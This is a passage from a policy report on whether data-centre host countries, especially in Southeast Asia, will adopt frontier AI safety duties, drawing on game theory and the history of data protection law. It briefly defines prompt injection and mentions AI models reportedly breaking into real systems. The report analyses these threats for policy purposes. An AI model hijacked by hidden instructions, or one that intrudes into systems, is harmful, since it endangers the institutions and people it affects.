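The team chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, and it warns against generalising from them. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country included. Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and Saudi Arabia are missing, which is a serious gap for a question about where companies put data centres.

The team also built its categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. Counting one record per section shows where rules are dense, not how strict they are. The count leaves out defence and national security rules, which some governments may use to handle the gravest risks. These limits cast little doubt on the central finding, because it rests on a near-total absence of binding duties on developers rather than on small differences between countries.

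### Southeast Asia's voluntary rules

The Southeast Asian countries missing from the sample mostly fit the pattern, and several have gone less far than the countries in it. Their common reference points are two voluntary guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional bloc that usually works by consensus. The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, from February 2024, sets out principles such as transparency, fairness and security for organisations that design or use AI. An expanded guide on generative AI followed in January 2025. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft of the first guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment, while EU officials were encouraging Asian governments to adopt rules like Europe's.

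The guides draw much more on Singapore's work than on the EU's. The first follows the structure of a framework that Singapore had published for its own companies, and the expanded guide uses the same nine headings as Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). Those headings include incident reporting, testing and security, so the whole region now has advice on the subjects of several frontier duties.

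Singapore's domestic rules are the most developed form of that advice. Besides the 2024 framework, the government has issued guidelines on securing AI systems, a testing framework called AI Verify, and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Together they cover adversarial testing and resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. According to Schwab and colleagues, AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. All of this is voluntary for developers. The 2024 framework recommends reporting incidents above a threshold of seriousness but does not set the threshold. It also proposes a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, a scheme to accredit testers. The only firm commitment is the government's promise, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models itself.

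These documents could help a company that wants to test its product carefully, but they do less to get a reluctant developer to do so.

ASEAN's leaders also agreed in October 2025 to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network for cooperation on research and expertise. It could help smaller governments that cannot afford their own evaluators. As elsewhere, governments have started with a way to learn about models, and the declaration does not require companies to submit them.

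Indonesia, the region's largest market, has chosen presidential regulations over a statute. In June 2026 the communications ministry sent the State Secretariat two drafts, one on AI ethics and one with a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reports that they set broad principles while seeking investment in talent and infrastructure. The roadmap is largely about ministries and regional governments adopting AI for economic growth, according to Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*. The drafts were still under review on 10 September. The deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said a presidential regulation can respond to new technology faster than a law can (Alfred 2026, *Bikin Undang-Undang Terlalu Lama, Pemerintah Pilih Perpres untuk Atur Kilat Perkembangan AI*, in the newspaper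 Koran Jakarta).

Patria said the government might turn the rules into a statute once the regulation was working, and that members of parliament had begun to discuss one. He also said the government wanted to watch other countries first, because some that had drafted AI laws had needed to revise them when the technology changed. A week later, in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), he described the ethics rules as still in preparation. His public warnings have since focused on particular uses, as in Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). Indonesia already has regulators in both of those sectors.

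Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted in 2025 on principles for an AI law that would regulate by level of risk and leave much of the detail to sector regulators, but this had not led to a statute by the end of that year. Members of the Philippine Congress have filed a series of AI bills, including a 2025 Senate bill to create a national AI commission, but none had become law by the end of 2025.

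Vietnam has passed an AI law and Malaysia is preparing one, so soft law may not last across Southeast Asia. The question for both countries is whether the law applies to the companies that develop AI models.

### When rules for downstream firms reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a law on deployers alone can be worse than no law. In the game, a developer creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a firm that makes a medical chatbot, adapts it and sells the result.

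In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. Each pays a cost that rises with the square of its contribution. Revenue grows in proportion to final safety, which assumes that customers value it, and the companies split the revenue in a proportion they agree on beforehand. The developer moves first and can predict how the specialist will respond. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company. A company that can't make a profit under the rules abstains, and then neither earns anything.

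Suppose all the cost and revenue coefficients equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each earns 0.5 for every unit of final safety. With no regulation, each company adds safety until one more unit would cost more than 0.5, which happens at a contribution of 0.25. Final safety is then 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist only. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49, at a cost of about 0.240. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer receives the same 0.245 without spending anything, which beats the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

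A lower floor can reduce safety further. At 0.38, the developer again does better by contributing nothing, and final safety drops to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level of 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing, so the floor has no effect. A floor at or above 0.5 cannot reduce safety. A "weak" floor is therefore one below the level the companies would have reached without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in which neither company takes all of it, some weak floor reduces safety.

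If the regulator instead covers both companies, with a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company keeps 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. Both would have preferred this outcome from the start, but without the rules neither could trust the other to invest so much. In 49,686 simulated games where companies choose performance as well as safety, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could again backfire.

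This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown the effect in a real AI market. Several of its assumptions limit how far it applies to host countries.

The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software firm can improve an AI model's medical answers, but it can't guard the developer's copy of the weights, and it may be unable to remove a dangerous capability from a model it can access only through the developer's servers. If the specialist can't make up for the developer's neglect, the developer gains less by leaving the work to it, so the mechanism fits ordinary product safety better than catastrophic risk.

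The model also assumes a single regulator whose rules cover the whole market. A real developer sells the same AI system in dozens of countries and would be unlikely to neglect it because Thailand had regulated Thai banks. It might cut back on work that benefits only Thailand, such as testing in Thai. Developers would be more likely to neglect the system itself if many countries regulated deployers but not developers, which is roughly what the mapping suggests they are doing.

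Foreign law can block the effect. In the worked example, if a rule elsewhere held the developer to its original 0.25, final safety would stay at 0.5 and the specialist's floor of 0.49 would do no harm. A host country that regulates only deployers is therefore relying on the EU and the American states more than it may realise. Article 55 of the EU Act could set a floor for developers if the Commission enforces it. California's law sets a weaker floor because the developer writes the standard the state holds it to.

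Finally, the developer can do less on safety only if it expects the specialist to comply. ASEAN's voluntary guides give it little reason to expect that, so they are unlikely to backfire. They could backfire if governments later turned the advice for deployers into law without also regulating developers. Local firms would then bear much of the cost. In the example with the floor of 0.49, the specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, while the developer's rises by almost a third.

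## The case that hosts will keep rules light, and the case that host law matters little

Host governments also have an economic reason to keep rules on frontier developers light, because they compete with each other for data centres and AI firms. Developers could avoid stricter rules by placing activities in countries where the rules are lighter, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

Other writers think host countries lose little by staying out of frontier regulation. Some doubt that a country without a frontier developer can change how these companies build models. Another argument is that a developer is already bound by its home country's law wherever it trains.

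### How competition could hold rules down

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a game between governments and companies. It begins with one government that takes other countries' rules as given.

That government usually regulates conduct on its own territory first, because it has police, staff and information there and can enforce the rule cheaply.

Companies facing a rule comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still serving the same customers. A car maker gains little by moving, because customs officers can stop its cars at the border. A company that delivers its product over the internet can move much more easily. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law gave it a fair-use defence, and so avoided liability in the EU even though Europeans could use the service.

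The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. Congress extended US law with the CLOUD Act in 2018, after a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI. American companies served with a warrant or subpoena must now produce the data wherever they store it.

When several governments are setting rules, companies can also influence the rules of the country they move to. A company that saves money by relocating can share the savings with its new host through jobs, salaries and exports. The host then has a reason to keep its rules light, and much of the harm falls on people in other countries. Lancieri and colleagues treat this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light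 regulation, and had more reason to please them once they employed many people there. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

A data centre host such as Malaysia is in a similar position. It receives the investment and construction work, while the victims of an accident involving a model run there could be anywhere. Its government would be most tempted to drop duties tied to the site, such as security inspections or local incident reports. It has less competitive reason to avoid requiring developers to publish a safety framework, since a developer that has already published one for California could comply at almost no extra cost.

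Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation between blocs, rather than an outright race to the bottom, because governments now regard leadership in AI as too important to accept another country's regime. But they warn that companies could play governments off against each other, citing the California governor's 2024 veto of a frontier safety bill, which they attribute to industry pressure. That example is weaker now because California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later and two other states copied it.

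Lancieri and colleagues also acknowledge that evasion is "relatively rare", partly because companies know that a government can extend its law to reach them abroad. The EU has already done this by tying the frontier duties to its market. Lancieri and colleagues do identify a gap in copyright. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU, which gives companies an incentive to train elsewhere.

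Hosts may keep their rules light even if no developer would move, because a minister only has to believe that a safety law would drive away a data centre. The size of the fines gives that belief little support. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.05% of the $2.2 billion that Microsoft pledged to Malaysia. Inspections, delays and the disclosure of commercial secrets would probably worry a developer more.

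Hosts may also be competing with the United States. In a ProMarket summary of their work, Lancieri and colleagues describe President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which rescinded several federal safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. A Gulf state cannot easily offer an American company lighter rules when the US federal government is trying to remove its own.

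### What developers have warned about

Developers have encouraged the belief that regulation drives work away, but most of their warnings concern something other than frontier safety duties.

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) told a White House consultation that state AI laws were creating "regulatory arbitrage" that benefited China. It complained that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, but it did not threaten to move. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reads the passage as a warning that development will shift to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than OpenAI did. Anthropic's submission to the same consultation did say that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but it blamed a shortage of energy.

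In April 2025, responding to a consultation on copyright, OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". A year later it paused Stargate UK, a data centre project planned to start with 8,000 advanced chips. OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as copyright rules.

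The warning most closely related to the frontier duties came in May 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Giving up a market is much more expensive than moving a data centre, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice.

These statements are reasonable evidence that developers consider electricity prices and copyright law when they decide where to build, but they give a host government very little evidence about whether a duty to report incidents would deter them.

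### Whether the burden is overstated

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments have accepted a false trade-off between safety and speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He writes mainly about the race between the United States and China, but competition between hosts also rests on one of the assumptions he disputes, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.

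Much of Abiri's evidence comes from other industries. Financial start-ups that joined a supervised testing scheme run by Britain's financial regulator received 15 percent more funding and were 50 percent more likely to raise capital. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, as reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines. Abiri follows Bradford in blaming Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and rigid labour markets than on digital regulation.

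These examples show that a regulator can be quick and helpful, but they don't measure what a frontier safety duty costs. The British scheme offered start-ups a supervised way into the market, which is very different from imposing new obligations on a large developer. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, not regulation with no regulation.

His Chinese evidence is more relevant. China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed the assessment. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documents. The American and European frontier duties should cause less delay, because they do not require a regulator's approval before a model is released.

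Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform passed after the 2008 crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. A host country could make the same mistake if it copied the frontier duties without the thresholds that exempt small companies, because its own start-ups would then have to follow rules designed for companies like OpenAI.

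The competition argument therefore better explains why a host would avoid going first or going beyond the EU and California than why it would refuse duties that developers already meet elsewhere.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks frontier duties are a poor use of effort for countries without a frontier developer, which he calls middle powers. His January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addresses the organisations and funders that lobby for AI safety laws.

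Like Iradukunda, Leicht thinks developers won't build a separate model for each market. A middle power that imposes frontier duties is therefore trying to control decisions made in the United States or China.

Leicht praises the safety chapter of the EU's Code as an effective tool, but he doubts that the European rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. He also expects a developer that finds a requirement too burdensome to enlist the US government and use its own economic weight to get around it. Malaysia or Thailand would have less bargaining power than the EU, so this second argument applies more strongly to them.

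He also thinks that regulating foreign companies through market access depends on drawing little attention, which gets harder each time a regulator tries it. He sees the EU's data protection law as perhaps the great success of the method, but thinks each later attempt meets resistance sooner. He doesn't expect even a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

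Trying to impose safety duties through host law also has drawbacks. A middle power has limited leverage over Washington and would be using it on rules that mainly benefit other countries. Safety advocates who ask for such rules lose influence with their own governments, and their opponents in the United States can dismiss safety regulation as a European import.

Leicht wants them to work on how AI affects their own countries. He argues that governments that can't regulate the models should pay for defences against their misuse, since criminals will see rich countries with slow governments as good targets. They should also plan for job losses. The United States can tax its AI companies and redistribute the money, but a country whose workers lose income to American AI services can't do this. He also fears that countries that feel threatened by AI might start conflicts or try to halt its development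 by restricting the supply of chips.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht recommended tying parts of national industry to American AI development in ways that benefit both sides.

Events since January have strengthened the case for some host duties. Leicht wrote before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, and Australia announced its plan. After the Medicare breach, Albanese could present frontier duties as protection for Australians. That answers much of Leicht's objection that such duties require a country to sacrifice its own interests, but it doesn't show that Australia could enforce them if Washington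 objected.

Leicht's argument also applies unevenly to the six duties. It is strongest against a host that wants its own model tests or risk assessments, since these aim to change how a developer builds a model, and a small country would struggle to insist on them. A duty to report incidents doesn't interfere with model development, and a government that learns quickly that a model has attacked a hospital or a ministry can defend itself better, which is the kind of resilience Leicht favours. Security requirements for a data centre on the host's territory don't depend on controlling decisions in San Francisco either. A country could accept most of his advice and still want these two duties.

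Schwab and colleagues take his critique seriously but argue that obligations on development and obligations on deployment can't simply replace each other. A hospital regulator can check how doctors use a model, but it can't find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. They agree that middle powers acting alone can't write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but they think these countries can build the practical systems that international agreements need, such as ways to report incidents.

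### Home law that follows the developer

Host duties may also be unnecessary if a developer's home law applies wherever the developer trains its models. The CLOUD Act is a precedent, because it places the obligation on the company regardless of where the server is. SB 53 has a similar effect, since a company based in San Francisco keeps its duties even if it trains in the Gulf.

A home regulator can also enforce the law more easily. It can demand internal documents and pursue the company's executives and assets. A host government can seize servers, but the engineers who understand the model are usually abroad.

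A dozen host laws would also impose costs that a single home law avoids. Lancieri and colleagues point out that companies under overlapping regimes must spend money to understand each set of rules and may have to adapt their products, which makes the products worse or more expensive. Bank supervisors already divide oversight between a bank's home country and the countries where it operates.

A host that relies on home law takes the risk that the home country will weaken that law. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for voluntary cooperation with the federal government and for relief from state rules on frontier model security. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) noted that federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws, could instantly eliminate more than 781 pending AI bills. Preemption can also override state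 laws already enacted. The Senate has refused once to block state regulation, but another Congress could decide differently, and host countries would have no vote. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes middle powers to decisions made elsewhere.

Home law also serves the home government first. The CLOUD Act gives American investigators access to data in Malaysia without giving Malaysian investigators the same access to data in California. Incident reports go to the home regulator.

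The other problem is that some developers have no home law that imposes the frontier duties. China requires security assessments and filings, but its rules mostly cover the content produced by AI services offered to the public. Canada has no general AI law, and the Canadian developer Cohere could cross the compute threshold with its next model. The UAE could produce a frontier developer too.

Foreign law can sometimes fill the gap. The EU can regulate a Chinese company that sells its model in Europe. But as OpenAI complained, governments find it harder to enforce their laws against Chinese companies. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that a British law would need international scope because developers are scattered around the world and the effects of their models cross borders easily. The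 UK has since delayed its bill.

Host law could matter more for these developers, but it would be hard to enforce. If a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, a Thai ministry has little it can withhold from the company and can mainly act against the Thai firms that run the model. For American developers, home law is a reasonable substitute for host rules on testing and risk assessment as long as the state laws survive, but it does not adequately replace a duty to tell the host about accidents.

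### Where the four views part

People who expect the duties to spread disagree with the three more sceptical camps on four questions. Each is open to evidence.

- Do copied laws keep their hard duties? The best evidence would be an enacted host law that binds the developer itself, with a deadline and a penalty.
- Does outside pressure produce real compliance or only compliance on paper? Look for inspections, fines and incident reports in countries that adopted foreign rules under pressure.
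- What leverage do other governments have over hosts? It would count as evidence if a host tightened its rules because it would otherwise lose chips, finance or access to a market.
- Can developers gain by moving? The test is whether a developer has moved work because of a safety duty and escaped that duty without giving up the customers it wanted to keep.

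## What happened when data protection law spread

Governments have been copying European data protection law for decades, so there is a long record of which duties survive copying. Data protection laws regulate how organisations collect, store, use and disclose information about identifiable people. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The EU set common rules for its members in a 1995 directive and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

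### How far the laws spread

In *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries that he knew had such laws by March 2025, up from 76 in 2011 and 128 in late 2018. An average of 5.4 more countries have legislated each year since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973. Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, examined 240 jurisdictions and found laws in 179, covering about 80 percent of the world's population. Every major market in Southeast Asia now has a data protection law, according to the software industry association BSA (2026).

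Greenleaf (2018), in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+*, measured how European these laws are by counting how many of ten principles from the EU's 1995 directive each one contains. The ten include an independent regulator, limits on sending data abroad and extra protection for sensitive data. The directive added them to nine basic elements shared by two agreements of the early 1980s, the OECD's privacy guidelines and a Council of Europe treaty. A law needs those nine elements to count as a data privacy law.

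The 75 laws outside Europe averaged at least seven out of ten in 2018. The twenty largest economies among them averaged six, and the Asian average was five, according to Greenleaf (2018), in *Asian Data Privacy Laws*. Larger economies may have copied less because they had more bargaining power. The score measures only the text of a law, so a principle that nobody enforces still earns a point. In an earlier study, summarised by the blog barnoldlaw (2012), Greenleaf described the resemblance as "on paper" and noted that Malaysia, Vietnam and India had left the public sector out of their laws.

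The GDPR strengthened the trend. In *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (Swift, 2023), Greenleaf says that up to 67 countries outside Europe showed the GDPR's influence by 2023, and that "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal."

### What Europe offered in return

Part of the attraction of EU-style data protection law was that personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Exporters sending data anywhere else generally need safeguards such as standard contract clauses, which take money and lawyers' time.

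A country qualifies for an EU adequacy decision if its data protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, as Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark explain in *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*. The Commission studies the country's law, its regulator and its government's access to personal data, then publishes a draft decision. A board of European data protection authorities gives an opinion, the member states vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. The Commission reviews each decision periodically and can withdraw it. The EU's top court can also annul a decision, as it has done twice for the United States.

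In East Asia only Japan and South Korea have obtained adequacy, and their routes show how much the reward could buy.

Japan had a data protection law from 2003, but ministries enforced it. By Greenleaf's account, they made seven recommendations in seven years and issued no compliance orders. Japan amended the law in 2015 to create an independent regulator and then applied for adequacy. The regulator closed some of the remaining gaps with supplementary rules that cover only data from Europe. For example, the general law let a company post a notice on its website and then disclose people's data unless they opted out. The supplementary rules restricted this for European data. The Commission approved the arrangement in January 2019, so Europeans' data had stronger protection in Japan than Japanese people's data did.

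South Korea already had the strongest data protection law in Asia, but its privacy commission was not independent of the ministry. The country first limited its application for an EU adequacy decision to online services, which a separate, independent commission supervised. In 2020 it changed the law to make the privacy commission independent, and in December 2021 it obtained a broader decision. Those reforms benefited Koreans as well as Europeans. In its first review, the European Commission (2026) found that Korean and European law had converged further, but recommended improving enforcement and the handling of data transfers to other countries.

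Adequacy decisions cannot explain most of the spread, because few countries received one. The Commission has issued 17, only nine of them for countries outside Europe, while more than a hundred countries outside Europe have data protection laws. Some governments hoped to qualify later, while others wanted to reassure foreign customers or copied the GDPR because it was the obvious model. Kenya's 2019 Act closely resembles the GDPR, and Nigeria gave the GDPR and European court rulings "persuasive effect" where its own rules had gaps, as Boshe and Goberna Caride describe in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*.

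Trade deals have also discouraged strict data protection rules. Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the trans-Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, which limits their freedom to restrict data exports. In July 2025, as part of a tariff deal, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection, although the US has no general federal privacy law.

### What six Southeast Asian countries kept

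None of the six countries in the table has an adequacy decision, so they show what governments keep when no foreign authority checks the result.

| | Law | Taken from European law | Dropped or added | Delay before enforcement | Enforcement up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2012, amended 2020 | Purpose limits, access and correction, limits on transfers abroad | Leaves out public agencies; regulator sits inside a government agency; fines up to 10% of local turnover since 2022 | Under 2 years | Regular published decisions since 2016; S$1 million in fines after a 2018 health data breach |
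| Malaysia | 2010, amended 2024 | Consent, protection of sensitive data, limits on transfers abroad | Leaves out federal and state government; commissioner answers to a minister; top fine for breaching the main principles raised from RM300,000 to RM1 million | Over 3 years | Few prosecutions, small fines |
| Thailand | 2019 | Much of the GDPR, including portability, data protection officers and 72-hour breach notice | Exempts state security work, parliament and the courts; administrative fines of up to 5 million baht | 3 years, after two postponements | First major fine in 2024; at least 20 million baht in total by August 2025 |
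| Indonesia | 2022 | Data protection officers, impact assessments, breach notice, fines of up to 2% of revenue | Exceptions for defence, policing and other state functions; regulator to answer to the president | 2-year transition; still no regulator in November 2026 | No administrative fines |
| Philippines | 2012 | Principles of the 1995 directive; covers government; separate commission | Partial exemption for foreigners' data handled by outsourcing firms; administrative fines only since 2022, with a 5 million peso cap | Over 3 years until the commission existed | Recommended prosecuting the elections chief in 2017 after a leak of voters' data |
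| Vietnam | Decree 2023, law 2025 | Consent, individual rights, impact assessments, breach notice | Ministry of Public Security is the regulator; separate cybersecurity law requires some local storage | 3 months for the decree, 6 for the law | Police cases against data traders; few published penalties on companies |

The six governments copied rules about companies fairly readily but were much less willing to bind themselves. Singapore and Malaysia left public bodies out, Thailand and Indonesia wrote wide exceptions, and Vietnam put the police ministry in charge. In 2018, Greenleaf pointed out that the Thai bill's regulator was not independent, its fines were too small, and its exemptions for the police and security agencies were sweeping. Parliament passed the bill the next year with those features largely intact.

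Low fines are an even bigger problem for frontier duties than for data protection. Thailand's maximum administrative fine for data protection violations is roughly US$150,000, enough to worry a small clinic but hardly a frontier developer. Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam have passed laws that allow fines based on turnover, but none has used such a fine against a large foreign technology company.

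Exempting the state would do less damage to a frontier AI law than to a data protection law. A government is usually one of the largest holders of personal data in its country, so a data protection law that exempts it leaves much of that data unprotected. Few host governments train frontier models, although the UAE could be an exception because of its close ties to its AI companies.

### Which duties travelled

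All six countries now require organisations to notify breaches. Singapore's and Malaysia's first laws did not, but both countries added the duty later. Breach notification was already common in 2018, when Greenleaf checked 30 non-European laws for the newer requirements associated with the GDPR. Fifteen required it, ten required data protection officers, four required impact assessments for high-risk processing, and three required companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. He counted twenty laws whose regulators could issue binding decisions and fines, although his list names only eighteen countries.

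The tally dates from a few months after the GDPR took effect, so the figures are low partly because countries had had little time to act. Indonesia, Vietnam and Kenya have since made impact assessments compulsory. But the order in which countries adopted the duties is still informative. A breach notice is one message with a deadline, and it tells the government something it wanted to know. An impact assessment is useful only if someone at the regulator can judge its quality.

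Incident reporting is the closest parallel among the frontier duties, and this record is a good reason to expect hosts to copy it first. But people whose data leaks often find out, because criminals sell it or call them, and they complain. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, there may be no outside victim to contradict a company that stays silent.

Catastrophic risk assessments and safety frameworks look more like data protection impact assessments. Host countries may eventually require them, but a ministry without specialists would probably file them unread.

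All six laws require organisations to keep personal data secure, usually in general language that leaves the details to regulators and guidelines. A host country could easily copy a duty to secure model weights in the same form, but the duty would mean little until somebody wrote the standard.

Independent audits have the least precedent in data protection law. The GDPR does not generally require companies to hire outside auditors. India's 2023 data protection act goes further and requires this of data holders that the government designates as significant, although the obligation does not apply until 2027. Only Illinois imposes an independent audit duty on frontier developers.

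Vietnam also kept a European duty but changed who benefits from it. Under the GDPR, a company normally keeps its impact assessment to itself and consults the regulator only if serious risks remain. In Vietnam, companies must file theirs with the Ministry of Public Security, along with a separate assessment of transfers abroad. The ministry can therefore learn what data companies hold and where they send it. If Vietnam treated frontier duties the same way, developers would have to describe their models' dangerous capabilities and security measures to a police ministry, and might keep their best models out of the country.

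### How long weak laws lasted

Implementing a data protection law took longer than passing it. In November 2018, Greenleaf found that nine countries, including Brazil, had laws providing for a data protection authority but had not yet appointed one. The Philippines set up its commission in 2016, more than three years after passing its law. Vietnam moved fastest because it gave the work to an existing ministry, as most governments in Schwab and colleagues' sample have done with AI.

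Indonesia is the slowest of the six. Companies have had to comply since October 2024, but in July 2026 the government was still finalising the regulator, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026). A detailed implementing regulation followed, and Juwita (2026), in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, reported that enforcement was waiting for the president to approve the authority. On 4 November the final draft of the decree was with the president (Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi*, 2026). Simpson nevertheless lists Indonesia among the countries that had introduced new privacy agencies, which shows that counts of laws and regulators can overstate what is in place.

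Malaysia took 14 years to strengthen its first data protection law. The 2024 amendments came into force in stages during 2025. They added breach notification and data protection officers, gave people a right to move their data between providers, and made companies that process data for others directly responsible for security. The law still does not cover the government. Greenleaf (2025) called it "still a poor law after 2024 reforms, but definitely improving."

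Singapore took eight years to add breach notification and higher fines. Vietnam had scattered privacy rules from 2010, replaced them with a general decree in 2023 and upgraded the decree to a statute in 2025. The new law allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's previous year's revenue for unlawful transfers abroad, and up to ten times the proceeds for trading in personal data. It is much tougher on companies than the decree, but the Ministry of Public Security is still in charge.

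If frontier duties followed the pace of Singapore and Malaysia, a weak law passed in 2027 would get its strict provisions between 2035 and 2041. AI policy has moved faster than privacy policy so far, so the interval may well be shorter. Vietnam took two years to go from decree to statute, which is probably a better guide for a government that has already decided it wants control. Amendments also come more often now. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf judged for the first time that revisions of existing laws mattered more than new ones. Specific dates are hard to forecast, though. In 2018 he expected Indonesia to pass its law the following year, but it took four years.

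### Brazil's route to a working regulator

Brazil's law, the LGPD, passed in August 2018, partly through European influence and partly through luck. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal and the start of the GDPR gave it momentum, and supporters wanted it passed before that year's presidential election. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that Congress might not have voted in time if Brazil had stayed in the World Cup, because a victory would have brought a national holiday.

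The first version of Brazil's data protection law was weak in the same places as Southeast Asian laws. The authority began inside the president's office, and the maximum fine was 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation. The authority imposed its first fine in July 2023, on a small telemarketing company. Unlike the Southeast Asian countries, however, Brazil strengthened its authority, giving it formal autonomy in 2022. The EU granted Brazil an adequacy decision on 27 January 2026 as part of a wider trade partnership, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* records that the Commission assessed the authority's independence and powers and the state's access to data.

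Brazil and South Korea both made their regulators more independent before the European Commission approved their data protection as adequate. This suggests that a reward that depends on passing an inspection can get countries to adopt the parts of a law they leave out when they only copy it, though both countries also had domestic reasons for reform.

### Where the comparison fails

The AI Act offers host countries no reward like a GDPR adequacy decision. A developer can serve European customers from a data centre in Malaysia if it complies with Article 55, whatever Malaysian law requires. Malaysian companies would have the same access to the European market whether or not Malaysia copied the article. Countries had a stronger incentive to adopt privacy law, so hosts will probably adopt frontier duties less readily than the spread of privacy law suggests.

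The two kinds of law also regulate very different organisations. Privacy law covers millions of hospitals, banks, shops and schools, nearly all of them local, so a new authority can start with cases it is likely to win and learn from them, as Thailand's did when it fined a computer retailer in 2024. Frontier duties would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, most of them foreign and richer than the ministry supervising them. The ministry would have no small local cases to learn from, and each dispute could involve another government.

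Frontier safety duties would be easier to supervise than data protection law because they would apply to few companies. Indonesia needs a large authority to supervise every organisation that holds personal data, but a handful of capable officials could read a dozen safety frameworks and take calls about incidents. The delays in Indonesia and the Philippines came partly from having to build a new institution, and a frontier law could avoid this by using an existing cybersecurity agency.

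Local demand for privacy law and AI safety law also differs. Exporters, outsourcing firms and people tired of scam calls wanted better privacy rules. Until the Medicare breach, few voters anywhere had a personal reason to ask for an AI safety framework. Even with local support, privacy law has had limited effect on the largest technology companies. Greenleaf writes in *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws* that by 2026 the laws had reached an impasse in their conflict with surveillance capitalism.

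### Data protection authorities and AI

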